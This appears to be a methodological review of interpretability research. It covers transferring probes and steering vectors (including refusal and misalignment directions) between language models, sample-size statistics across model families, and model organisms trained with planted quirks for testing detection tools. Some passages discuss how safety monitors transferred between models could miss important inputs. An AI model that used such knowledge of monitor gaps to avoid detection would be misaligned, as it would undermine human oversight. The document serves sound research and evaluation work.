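Their sentiment probe is the average activation on 50 positive reviews minus the average on 50 negative ones. Their correctness direction is built similarly from right and wrong answers to 50 questions. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they pick the option whose activation lies furthest along that direction. They also transferred a refusal direction, which makes a model decline requests. For all three, they mapped the source model's activations on the defining prompts into the target's space and rebuilt the probe or direction from the mapped activations. They used the target's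 labels only to score the results and to build the target's own version for comparison.

They measured success as recovery:

R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0).

E_0 is the result without any tool, E_native the result with the target's own tool, and E_carried the result with the tool from the other model. On TruthfulQA, for example, Gemma-2-9B chose the right answer 43% of the time with ordinary scoring and 82% of the time with its own correctness direction. If a direction carried over from another model reached 73%, its recovery would be (73 − 43) / (82 − 43), or 77%.

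The ratio means little if the target's own tool barely works, because the denominator is then close to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore left out any target whose own correctness direction improved accuracy by less than five points. On ARC, a set of school science questions, this removed the two smallest models. Llama-3.2-1B's own direction lowered its accuracy from 37% to 34%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's raised it only from 45% to 49%. The average recovery thus excludes two models in which the recipe failed. High recovery means that a carried tool does about as well as a native one in models where the native one works. For sentiment, they reported plain accuracy, because a native probe near chance would have made the ratio unstable.

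### Which prompts the map has seen

Recovery depended heavily on which prompts the researchers used to fit the map. The table gives averages over the pairs. For comparison, the targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%, and guessing would give 50%.

| Prompts used to fit the map | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy | Refusal recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% | 54% |
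| Those plus unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool reads | 88% | 98% | 89.6% | 102% |
| Those plus similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% | 88% |
| Mathematics problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% | 2% |
| Control: random source direction, mapped with the ordinary questions | −149% | −3% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Control: random direction in the target | −150% | −6% | 52.2% | 1% |

Recovery can be negative because picking answers with a useless direction gives worse results than the model's ordinary scoring. The 16% recovery for ARC is consistent with no transfer, since its 95% interval runs from −23% to 46% after accounting for pairs that share models.

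That figure is low even though the ordinary questions included 600 from ARC. Those questions came without answers, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer. When the researchers added the unlabelled answer options for ten questions from each dataset, ARC recovery rose to 43%. It reached 77% with 50 questions per dataset and 88% with 200. Fitting a map on text about the right topic may therefore not be enough if the text is of the wrong kind.

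Model family made little difference once the map was trained on suitable prompts. Recovery on TruthfulQA was 99% within families and 98% across them. Model size mattered mainly on ARC, where recovery ranged from −25% to 89% for the two smallest source models but was at least 86% for every source model with 2.6 billion or more parameters.

Transferring a direction or probe is more useful when the target model's developers have few labels. The transferred ARC direction did about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target, so a team with 50 labelled questions would do better to build its own. For sentiment, a probe transferred using ten unlabelled reviews was nine percentage points more accurate than one built from ten labelled reviews.

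### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues attribute these differences to coverage, meaning how much the prompts used to fit the map vary along the direction the tool uses. If the prompts never varied in sentiment, for example, the regression would have no information about the sentiment direction in the target model.

Ridge regression allows an exact version of this idea. Take a direction in the source model's activation space along which the prompts have a total squared variation of s. (Strictly, it has to be one of the principal directions of the data.) The map keeps a fraction s / (s + λ) of the tool's component in that direction. The coverage score is the length of the tool after this shrinking, divided by its original length:

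c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, with S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX,

where δ is the tool's direction in the source model.

Suppose λ is 1 and a tool has two components, 0.6 and 0.8, which give it a length of 1. The prompts vary a lot along the first direction (s = 99) and very little along the second (s = 0.25). The map keeps 99% of the first component and 20% of the second, which leaves 0.594 and 0.16. The coverage score is √(0.594² + 0.16²), or 0.62, and most of it comes from the tool's smaller component. Adding prompts that raise s to 9 in the second direction would increase the score to 0.93.

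Armstrong and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. If the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus noise, the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the expected native one satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the tool and the pair of models. In the best case, with κ = 1, a coverage score of 0.99 limits the angle to about 8 degrees and a score of 0.88 to about 28 degrees. When κ is large, the bound rules out nothing.

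In more than 16,000 runs, recovery tended to rise with the coverage score. The rank correlation (1 means the two orders match perfectly) was between 0.67 and 0.71 for refusal and the two correctness benchmarks, and 0.45 for sentiment. Adding the tool's own kind of prompt raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.83 on ARC and from 0.63 to 0.90 for sentiment.

These correlations are less impressive than they seem, because the runs include maps that the researchers designed to have good or bad coverage. For a fixed map, the score mostly failed to predict which pairs of models would transfer well. Scores also can't be compared across tools. The map fitted on ordinary questions scored 0.58 on ARC and 0.64 on TruthfulQA, but recovery was 16% on one and 77% on the other. The score is most useful for checking whether a map needs more prompts for a particular pair of models and tool.

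### Why earlier maps failed

Coverage convincingly explains one earlier failure, in which maps fitted on one subject broke down on others. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the test with nine subjects and measured R², the share of variation in the target's activations that a map predicts. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and negative for a map that does worse than always predicting the average. Maps fitted on one subject averaged 0.48 on new prompts from that subject and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine averaged 0.47. The models did correspond on each subject, but a map fitted on one didn't reliably predict activations on the rest. Variety alone didn't solve the problem, since maps fitted on eight subjects averaged −0.62 on the ninth.

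Coverage may also explain a failure within one family, Gemma 2. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) includes a language-steering test on Bulgarian and English, one of several such tests. The 2-billion-parameter model reached an accuracy of 0.31 with its own vector and 0.01 with a vector carried from the 9-billion-parameter model. Languages that are more common in a large sample of web text tended to transfer better. This would be expected if the map had been fitted on text with little Bulgarian, although Armstrong and colleagues didn't test this case.

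Poor coverage can't explain every disappointing result. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Syed (2026) used ridge regression to transfer a misalignment direction between four model families. The transferred direction changed the target's behaviour, but random directions and directions at right angles to it changed the behaviour about as much. A map with poor coverage would make the transferred direction weak or badly aimed, but it wouldn't make random directions effective. Perhaps any sufficiently strong intervention would have changed the behaviour Syed measured. Without the random controls, the transfer would have looked successful.

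Agarwal (2026) reported that steering across architectures worked for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and got worse below that size. Armstrong and colleagues found no such drop when the map had good coverage: their two target models below that size recovered 97% and 102% of their own refusal effect. But the same two models had no useful ARC direction of their own and were poor sources for other models. Size may affect whether a model has a useful direction of its own more than whether a map can transfer one.

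*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) gives some of Agarwal's figures, which cover all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Directions carried over from another model had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the target model's own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The three-point advantage of the carried directions wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14). Win rate measures how often steering has an effect, not its size. The targets' own directions beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, so by this measure there was little native effect to recover.

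### Do probes carry better than steering vectors?

Sadeghi and Becker compared steering vectors and probes directly by transferring both between their three models. They point out that the two need different maps. Suppose model A's activation for some text is (x, y) and model B's is (2x, y). Adding the steering vector (1, 1) in A corresponds to adding (2, 1) in B. But a probe that computes x + y in A needs the weights (0.5, 1) in B to get the same score. The researcher therefore applies the map from A to B to a steering vector. For a probe, the researcher fits a map from B to A and multiplies the probe by that map's transpose.

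A good probe can look useless when transferred to another model with the wrong rule. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes to Gemma using the rule for steering vectors, the probes kept between −10% and 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes. With the correct rule, they kept 86% to 91%.

Armstrong and colleagues still got good results when they transferred their probes forward. This isn't a contradiction, because they compared each probe with the target model's own mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker found that the accuracy of a direction transferred forward largely follows the accuracy of that mean difference, which was poor in their Gemma model and good in the other two.

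For the main comparison, Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on Wikipedia text unrelated to truthfulness or sentiment. They measured how much of the target's own performance each transferred probe or steering vector kept, using the recovery formula with E_0 set to 0.5 for a probe's AUROC and to zero for a steering effect. Six ordered pairs of models and two concepts gave twelve comparisons.

Before running the experiments, the researchers fixed the rules for classifying the results. A ratio of at least 0.8 would count as strong sharing and one below 0.5 as weak. They would report a probe ratio only if the target's own probe had an AUROC of at least 0.6, and a steering ratio only if the target's own vector had a clear effect.

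| Verdict | Rule | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Probe shared | Probe at least 0.8, steering below 0.5 | 1 |
| Steering shared | Steering at least 0.8, probe below 0.5 | 0 |
| Both shared | Both at least 0.8 | 2 |
| Neither shared | Both below 0.5, and the map fits texts about the concept nearly as well as neutral text | 0 |
| Inconclusive | Anything else | 9 |

Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target's above-chance performance. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the target's steering effect, and in 11 of the 12 comparisons they kept less than the probe did. But nine comparisons were inconclusive under the rules, mostly because the steering ratio fell between 0.5 and 0.8, and Sadeghi and Becker describe the result as a tendency in three models.

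Part of the difference comes from the measures. AUROC can't exceed 1, and the targets' own probes were already close to that limit, so a carried probe can lose a third of its separation between the classes and still keep about 85% of the above-chance score. When Sadeghi and Becker converted the scores to a scale without this ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79% and beat steering in 9 comparisons instead of 11. The ceiling matters less for a third concept, whether the model could answer a question, because the targets' own probes scored further below it. For this concept, probes kept 89% to 96% and steering vectors kept 30% to 79%.

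The maps may also account for some of the steering loss. Their R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A similar gap lowered recovery for Armstrong and colleagues, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment with unlabelled concept texts in the data used to fit the map. A comparison could count as "neither shared" only if the map fitted well, and no map fitted well enough. This requirement kept the researchers from mistaking a bad map for a real difference between models, but it also meant that the experiment couldn't have produced a clear negative result.

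### Does a working tool mean a shared mechanism?

If a probe carried over from the source model works on the target, the target contains the concept in a form a linear classifier can read. It also shows that differences between the source's activations correspond to differences between the target's, on the kinds of prompt used to fit the map. A carried steering vector that works adds causal evidence, because the target's later layers must respond to the direction. If random directions fail, this is stronger evidence of correspondence than a similarity score such as CKA, which doesn't involve behaviour.

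Armstrong and colleagues go further and treat the transfer of the refusal direction as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models. Their highest recovery figures are weaker support for this than they look, because a map fitted on the kind of prompts used to build a probe or steering vector can partly reconstruct it in the target model. Suppose those prompts include unlabelled positive and negative reviews, and the source model's activations separate the two kinds well. The regression then learns roughly the target's average activations for each kind, so it maps the source's average for each kind to something close to the target's. The transferred sentiment probe ends up close to the target's own probe because the source's activations supply the information that labels would have given. This could happen even if the two models compute sentiment in completely different ways.

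The researchers sent random source directions through the map fitted on ordinary questions, where the directions recovered almost nothing, but did not repeat this control with the maps that worked best. If the added prompts differ mainly in sentiment, those maps might turn even a random direction partly towards the target's sentiment direction. Until someone runs this control, the 77% recovery on TruthfulQA with ordinary questions is arguably better evidence of correspondence than the 98% with answer options added, because the first map was not fitted on the kind of text the tool is applied to.

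A steering vector taken from another model can also work without matching the target model's own vector. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen into Gemma, the vectors' cosine similarities with Gemma's own were −0.17 and −0.02, no closer than those of vectors computed from shuffled labels. They still had 72% and 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own vector. Sadeghi and Becker think most of Gemma's vector lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment, and that the transferred vectors avoid these. Successful steering is therefore evidence of what a vector does in the target model, but its similarity to the target's own vector has to be measured separately.

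A shared direction doesn't imply a shared circuit, because different components could produce the direction in each model. Armstrong and colleagues used their correctness and sentiment tools only to read activations, not to steer, and they didn't test whether SAE features or circuits transfer between models. They cite a 2026 result by Usama and Chang that information shared by several models can be decoded from each but have little influence on what the models predict. To link transfer to a shared mechanism, researchers would have to find the components that write the direction in each model and check whether ablating them has the same effect.

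The mechanism may not matter to someone who only wants a working monitor. A team could move a probe for malicious intent from a small open model to a deployed one without labelling new examples, provided it had access to the deployed model's activations and had prompts that resemble the inputs on which the probe has to work. Such prompts are harder to collect for a safety monitor than for a sentiment probe, because the most important inputs may be ones that nobody thought to include. Even maps fitted on eight subjects predicted the target model's activations worse than a simple average did when the test subject was missing from their training prompts.

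## How much can be claimed from a few models?

Da Silva and colleagues tested steering methods in up to 36 models, and Armstrong and colleagues reported results for 110 pairs of models. These are large samples for interpretability research, but they provide less independent evidence than their size suggests, because many public models are related to one another and a single unusual model can affect dozens of pairs.

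### What public models share

Many developers fine-tune someone else's base model instead of training their own. For *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 176 language models from more than 80 organisations to study how to trace a model's ancestry. Sixteen were base models and the other 160 were descended from them. The researchers chose the models by ancestry, so this ratio doesn't describe public models in general, but it shows that models from ten organisations can all descend from the same base model. A circuit that formed in the base model will probably survive light fine-tuning, so finding it in all ten adds little evidence beyond finding it in one.

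Published descriptions of a model don't always include its ancestry, but researchers can test for it. Li and colleagues ran an existing test that compares only the models' outputs. It detected 91% of the true relationships, and 99% of the pairs it flagged were related.

Models with separate base weights can still have a lot in common. Developers train on much of the same public web text and reuse published code and training recipes. Some also use distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, so if two developers distil from the same model, both of their models pick up some of its behaviour.

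Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer, base architecture or approximate size had more similar errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the analysis controlled for those three factors. Choosing accurate models from different developers is therefore not enough to make them independent.

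*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and suggests shared web data as one cause. These figures probably exaggerate the similarity. The error is the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so two models that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had no training data in common. The paper also did not examine the models' internals, and models can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

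### The effective number of models

Survey statisticians have a formula for samples that contain relatives. Suppose a study covers n models, with m from each family, and r is the correlation between results from two models in the same family. If r is 0, knowing the family says nothing about the result. If r is 1, all the models in a family give the same result. The study then has about as much information as

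n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent models. To see why, suppose each model's result has variance σ². The average of n independent results has variance σ²/n. But each model also has m − 1 relatives in the sample, and its covariance with each of them is rσ². The variance of the average rises to σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/n, which is what a smaller independent sample would give.

Da Silva and colleagues studied 36 models from 14 families, an average of 2.57 models per family (m). If the correlation between models in the same family (r) is 0.7, the effective sample size is 36 / (1 + 1.57 × 0.7), or about 17. The table compares this study with two others, assuming equal family sizes.

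| Sample | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 models in 14 families | 36 | 24 | 17 | 14 |
| 41 models in 5 families | 41 | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 models in 2 families | 6 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2 |

At r = 0.7, the sample of 41 models contains less than half as much information as the sample of 36. Unequal family sizes reduce the effective sample size further. If one family supplied 23 of the 36 models and 13 other families supplied one each, a plain average over models would have an effective sample size of about 3 at r = 0.7. Averaging within each family first avoids most of this loss.

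The value of r depends on the finding, so researchers have to estimate it from their own data by comparing the variation between families with the variation within them. With two or three models per family, that estimate will be rough, so it is safer to report the effective sample size for a range of values of r.

The formula also assumes that different families are independent. If results from different families have a correlation of b, the effective number can't exceed 1/b, however many models a researcher adds. At b = 0.1, it stays below 10. Nearly all current models learn from the public web, and this shared influence is a problem for claims about every language model that someone could build, but not for claims about current models.

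### When a finding holds in every family tested

A perfect record in a few families is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a finding fails in a share p of all families and researchers test k families at random. The chance that it holds in all k is (1 − p)^k. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a perfect record is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

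| Families tested, with no failures | Share of families where the finding could still fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | up to 78% |
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 14 | up to 19% |

Bringing the limit below 10% would take 29 families without a failure. One failure among 14 families raises it from 19% to about 30%.

The family in which researchers discovered an effect shouldn't count towards k, because they wouldn't be testing the claim if that family hadn't shown the effect. Zheng and Shi, for example, found a shared core of copying heads in Llama and then found the same organisation in Mistral and Qwen. That is two replications, so the pattern could still be absent from as many as 78% of families.

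These limits assume that researchers draw families at random, but public models are a convenience sample. Researchers also tend to drop models that can't do the task. Both can make the tested families more alike than the untested ones, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows. Trott and colleagues therefore limited their claims to the 41 models they had observed.

Researchers can do better than the table in two ways. They can narrow the claim until they can test every case. For example, Tan and colleagues' catalogue of model releases contains 14 lineages, and a claim about only those 14 needs no statistics if someone tests them all. Researchers can also use an independent reason to expect the finding, like the one Trott gives for induction heads. The formula does not account for such reasons.

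### Resampling models instead of pairs

Armstrong and colleagues' 110 pairs come from only 11 models, and each model takes part in 20 pairs. If one model is unusual, all 20 of its results may be unusual. The researchers therefore calculated their intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, and they resampled models instead of pairs.

1. Draw 11 models at random from the original 11, putting each one back after drawing it. Some models will come up twice or more and others not at all.
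2. Weight each pair by how often its source and target came up. A pair with a missing model drops out.
3. Calculate the weighted average. Repeat the procedure many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The choice between resampling models and resampling pairs matters most for the 16% recovery on ARC with a map fitted on ordinary questions. Resampling models gave an interval from −23% to 46%, which includes zero. Resampling pairs would have given 2% to 30%, suggesting a small but real transfer. Across the results, intervals from resampling models were two to three times as wide as those from resampling pairs.

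Repeated runs don't make up for a small number of models. The main experiments used five seeds, each with new prompts, which averages out luck in the choice of prompts, but the results still cover only 11 models.

Even the wider intervals treat three Llama, three Qwen and three Gemma models as nine independent cases. Resampling families instead of models would fix this in principle. But with only five families, there are 126 possible resamples, and two of the families have a single member, so the interval wouldn't be very reliable.

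### Modelling families and their members together

A hierarchical model is the usual alternative. It describes each result as a sum:

effect in one model = overall average + deviation of its family + the model's own deviation.

Fitting a multilevel model to all the data at once estimates the average effect and how much the effect varies at each level. If most of the variation is between families, the uncertainty of the average depends mainly on the number of families. The fitted model also gives a range of effects to expect in a new family, which is often what readers want to know. Two or three families are too few to estimate the variation between families.

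Trott and colleagues' study of 41 models is a good example of what this adds. They used 192 short stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and a second character moves it while the first is either present or away. The researchers measured whether the first character's presence changed the odds a model gave the object's original location relative to its new one.

Tested separately, 14 of the 41 models showed a clear effect. The researchers then fitted the data from all the models together, letting the effect vary from one model to the next. On average, the character's presence lowered the log odds of the original location by 1.5 (standard error 0.37), which cut the odds to about a fifth. So there is good evidence of an average effect in this sample, although most of the individual tests didn't detect one.

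The proportion that passed, 34%, depends on which models were in the sample, so it shouldn't be read as the share of all language models that have the ability. When the researchers ran seven further models, most with about 70 billion parameters, all seven showed the effect. Adding them would raise the proportion to 21 of 48, or 44%.

Their analysis had a level for models but none for families. It probably understates the uncertainty, since they also found that models from the same family responded to the stories in similar ways. For example, they report that models are more likely to choose the original location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The average coefficient was −1.6, with a standard error of 0.43 calculated as if the 41 models were independent. With five equal families, the standard error would rise to about 0.76 if the within-family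 correlation, r, were 0.3, and to 1.06 if it were 0.7. At the higher value, the average would no longer be clearly different from zero. Nobody has estimated r for this coefficient, so either value could be wrong.

A large sample also helps researchers find out which models show an effect. In a regression on size, amount of training text and instruction tuning, only size predicted accuracy, which rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But the regression had no term for family, so part of this trend could come from other differences between families whose models differ in size. The most accurate model, OLMo 2 13B, was less than half the size of OLMo 2 32B.

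### A worked case with six models

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, May 2026) challenges the common assumption that circuits become harder to study as models grow. It compares three sizes of Pythia with three sizes of Qwen2.5. Pythia uses multi-head attention, and Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values.

Venkatesh tested the indirect-object task, induction on random sequences and recall of simple facts such as the capital of France. For the recall task, each model answered questions about facts it could recall and about facts that all three models in its family could recall. In each model, Venkatesh zeroed the values of attention heads one after another, starting with the heads whose removal did the most damage. The table gives the number of heads ablated before performance fell by 80%.

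| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts it knew | Facts its family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M couldn't do the induction task, so its entry there says nothing about a circuit.

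Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in one or two heads, and that the type of attention predicts this concentration better than model size does. Most deployed models share keys and values in some way, so if this result holds up, large models might be easier to interpret than researchers assume.

Venkatesh's text and tables don't fully agree. The text gives one or two ablations for induction in Qwen models, but the tables give six for two of them. The text gives a range of 4 to 135 for Pythia, but two Pythia models needed only two or three on the indirect-object task. A third discrepancy affects one of the main conclusions, that factual recall changes sharply between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The text gives eight ablations for the smaller model and one for the larger, while the results table gives one for both. If the table is right, the most important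 heads moved from layer 4 to layer 0, but by this measure the circuit was as concentrated in the smaller model as in the larger one.

The counts also use different units. Zeroing one set of values in Qwen2.5 disables every query head that shares it, which is six heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven in the other two, while in Pythia it disables one. Counted in query heads, destroying performance on the indirect-object task meant disabling 7, 6 and 7 heads in the three Qwen models and 5, 2 and 3 in the three Pythia models, which reverses the result. The original difference remains for facts that every model in the family answers correctly, where Pythia needed at least 50 heads. Researchers could make a fairer comparison in the same six models by zeroing the output of each query head separately.

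### Does the ablation damage everything?

In the two larger Qwen models, the heads critical for tracking names and those critical for recalling capital cities were all in the first layer. Within each model, the top heads for the two tasks belonged to the same group. The two tasks have little in common except that the model has to read the prompt, so these heads may supply something that nearly every task needs.

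There is some evidence that a component can be indispensable to a task without being part of a circuit specific to it. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports that zeroing any of the four first-layer heads in a small trained transformer severely damaged its performance, because these heads read the input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes one component of an attention layer whose removal destroyed performance, probably because it sets the typical size of later activations rather than doing anything sophisticated.

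Setting values to zero may also have side effects. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) explains that zeroing a head changes the queries, keys and values of every later layer. Its alternative is to record the model's attention weights in a normal run and reuse them in the ablated run, so that later heads attend to the same places. The two methods gave similar results there, but they may not for the first layer of Qwen2.5.

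As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that zeroing values isn't always destructive, but not that the first-layer heads are specific to the task. A better control would ablate other first-layer heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) includes such controls, with heads sampled at random from chosen layers. Matching the layers can change the conclusion. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating random heads from the same layers as the heads under study destroyed 97% of GPT-Neo's gain from induction, while ablating the same number of random heads without matching the layers destroyed 64%.

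The most direct check would be to ablate the same first-layer group in Qwen2.5 and measure the model's predictions on ordinary text and unrelated tasks. Venkatesh doesn't report this, so it is unclear whether the ablation breaks a circuit or most of the model.

### Two families make one comparison

Even better measurements of the six models couldn't show that grouped-query attention was responsible, because every model that used it was a Qwen model and every model with multi-head attention was a Pythia model. This is confounding, in which the supposed cause always occurs together with other differences that could explain the result. Venkatesh's limitations section lists training data, tokenizer and training recipe as such differences. The two families also differed in at least two other ways. Pythia runs its attention and feed-forward parts in parallel, and on the factual task Qwen received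 a question-and-answer prompt while Pythia received a sentence to complete.

Adding more sizes of Pythia and Qwen2.5 wouldn't help. If the type of attention had no effect and the two families differed in concentration for some other reason, Qwen2.5 would still be the more concentrated family half the time. With three families of each type, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six are most concentrated, so the three with Qwen2.5's type of attention would be the most concentrated by chance only once in 20 times. Six models from six families would therefore have been much more informative, although attention type could still be correlated with something else, such as release date.

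Venkatesh considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation, but the difference in units already accounts for part of the result. Da Silva and colleagues also found that function vectors could need far more heads in a Mistral model with grouped-query attention than in GPT-J, which has multi-head attention. That was a different kind of test, so it doesn't refute Venkatesh's explanation, but it gives a reason to doubt that grouped-query attention always concentrates a task in a few heads.

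Venkatesh also names the experiment that would settle the matter, training matched models with and without grouped-query attention. Both versions would see the same data in the same order and use the same tokenizer and recipe, and researchers would train several seeds of each. They would have to match either the number of heads or the total number of parameters, because sharing keys and values makes a model slightly smaller. They would count silenced query heads in both versions. A consistent difference across seeds would be good evidence that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits, at least at that size and with that data.

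A version that needs less compute would start from one multi-head model, convert a copy to grouped-query attention, and give both the same amount of further training. It would be less conclusive, because the copy might keep circuits that formed before the conversion.

### Choosing which models to test

The best models to add depend on the question.

| Question | Models to compare | What stays the same |
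|---|---|---|
| Is the result an accident of one training run? | Several seeds of one model | Architecture and training data |
| Does it change with scale? | Several sizes from one family | Data, tokenizer and most of the recipe |
| What causes it? | Matched training runs that differ in one choice | Everything except that choice |
| How widely does it hold? | Distant families | As little as possible |

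It is good to compare seeds first, because the variation between them is the baseline for judging differences between families. A claim about scale should draw on models with a wide range of sizes, ideally with more than one seed at some of those sizes.

Matched training runs are the most expensive option, but using small models keeps the cost down. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) changed the training data of small models to test how induction heads form. In a model with 14 million parameters, some induction heads became stronger or weaker and others resisted the change, but all kept their copying function. Changing the data directly provides causal evidence about its effect, which comparing finished public models can't provide.

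To test how broadly a finding holds, the most useful model to add is usually the one that differs most from those already in the study. If results within a family correlate at r = 0.7, six models split evenly between two families provide about as much evidence as 2.5 independent models. Adding six more from the same two families raises this only to 2.7. Six models from six families would count as six, if the families are independent. A team that can study eight models might therefore use three seeds of one small model and one model from each of five other families.

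Model families also differ in how developers post-trained them, which can matter even when the models behave alike. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* using model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to show a particular behaviour. Researchers often use them to check whether interpretability tools can find a behaviour known to be there.

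Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 model organisms from two base models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three harmless quirks: treating false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods to instil the quirks. Some trained the model on example conversations or on documents that described the quirk. Others used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. One method built the quirk into the DPO stage of OLMo's post-training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice.

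The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the quirk with four tools, including activation oracles and steering. For each quirk, the tools' success usually varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods rarely carried over to another quirk or base model. The method built into OLMo's post-training usually produced models that were among the hardest to interpret.

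Distillation made a large difference too. The researchers trained 96 more models on the outputs of the first set, giving each student the base model its teacher had not used. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 16% of the time in these students, compared with 41% in directly trained models. A tool that works well on one developer's model might therefore do much worse on a distilled model with the same behaviour.

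The study also shows why varying only the random seed isn't enough. Shuffling the training data hardly changed the results, so a researcher who used one training method and three data orders would have reported a precise score and missed most of the variation. The researchers had the resources to run this check only for the cake quirk. That quirk was hard to detect, so its scores were all low and had little room to differ.

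It is less certain that the training method affects interpretability itself. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check how often the target behaviour occurs, but also whether a model organism keeps its general abilities and whether its text and activations look natural. It lists *The Model Organism Lottery* as reporting only the first. This is slightly harsh, since Szablewski and colleagues also checked that the models wrote coherently and rarely showed the quirk in unrelated contexts. But models with equally frequent quirks could still differ in other ways that affect the tools' results. The base models are also small, and nobody knows whether the variation would be as large in a frontier model or for a behaviour such as deception.

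### A ladder of wordings

Researchers can avoid many overclaims by matching the wording of a claim to the models they tested. In the table below, each wording covers more models than the one above it.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "In this model" | A causal test in that model, with suitable controls |
| "In models trained this way" | The same result in several seeds |
| "In this family, up to 7 billion parameters" | Tests at several sizes across that range, with more than one seed at some of them |
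| "In the five families we tested" | The same test and threshold in at least one model from each, including any failures |
| "In most current open-weight families" | A list of those families and a random sample from it; with no failures, five families are the minimum for 95% confidence |
| "In transformer language models" | Tests across different attention designs, data and developers, and a reason to expect the finding in models nobody has examined |
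| "In language models" | All of the above, plus tests in state-space models and other designs |

Causal claims need separate evidence. A finding can hold in every family without anyone knowing why, and a matched experiment can establish a cause at only one model size. Claiming that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits requires matched training runs, however many families show the pattern. Venkatesh's results support only the kind of statement in the first few rows, namely that zeroing shared values disrupted factual recall after fewer ablations in three Qwen2.5 models than in three Pythia models.

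Overclaims can also enter the literature through citations. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs, lists as a key finding that "many circuits are universal across models of different sizes and training runs". The survey cites a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues for this. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), that paper identified a circuit of previous-token and induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. This evidence belongs in the first row of the table, but the survey's wording is close to the last row.

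A more accurate version would be "Elhage and colleagues (2021) identified an induction circuit in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found similar algorithms for a few simple tasks across several sizes of Pythia." This names the models, replaces "many circuits" with the ones researchers studied, and makes no claim about other model families.

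## When a finding does not replicate, what has failed?

When a researcher looks for a published mechanism in a new model and doesn't find it, the model may lack the mechanism, the test may not work in that model, or the original finding may have been wrong. The outcome is a negative result only if the test could have detected the effect and the data show it is absent or too small to matter. Otherwise the outcome is inconclusive, even if the measured effect was exactly zero.

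These checks help to separate the explanations, and the cheapest come first.

| Check | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Does the new model perform the behaviour at all? | Searching for the mechanism of something the model can't do |
| Do the tokenizer, prompt format and chat template preserve the task? | Giving the new model a different problem |
| Did layer, strength and number of components get equal tuning? | Comparing a tuned result with an untuned one |
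| Does the code handle this architecture correctly? | Reading or changing the wrong activations |
| Does the method find an effect known to exist in this model? | Relying on a method that can't detect anything there |
| Do other components compensate after ablation? | Mistaking a component with a backup for an idle one |

### Is the new model doing the same task?

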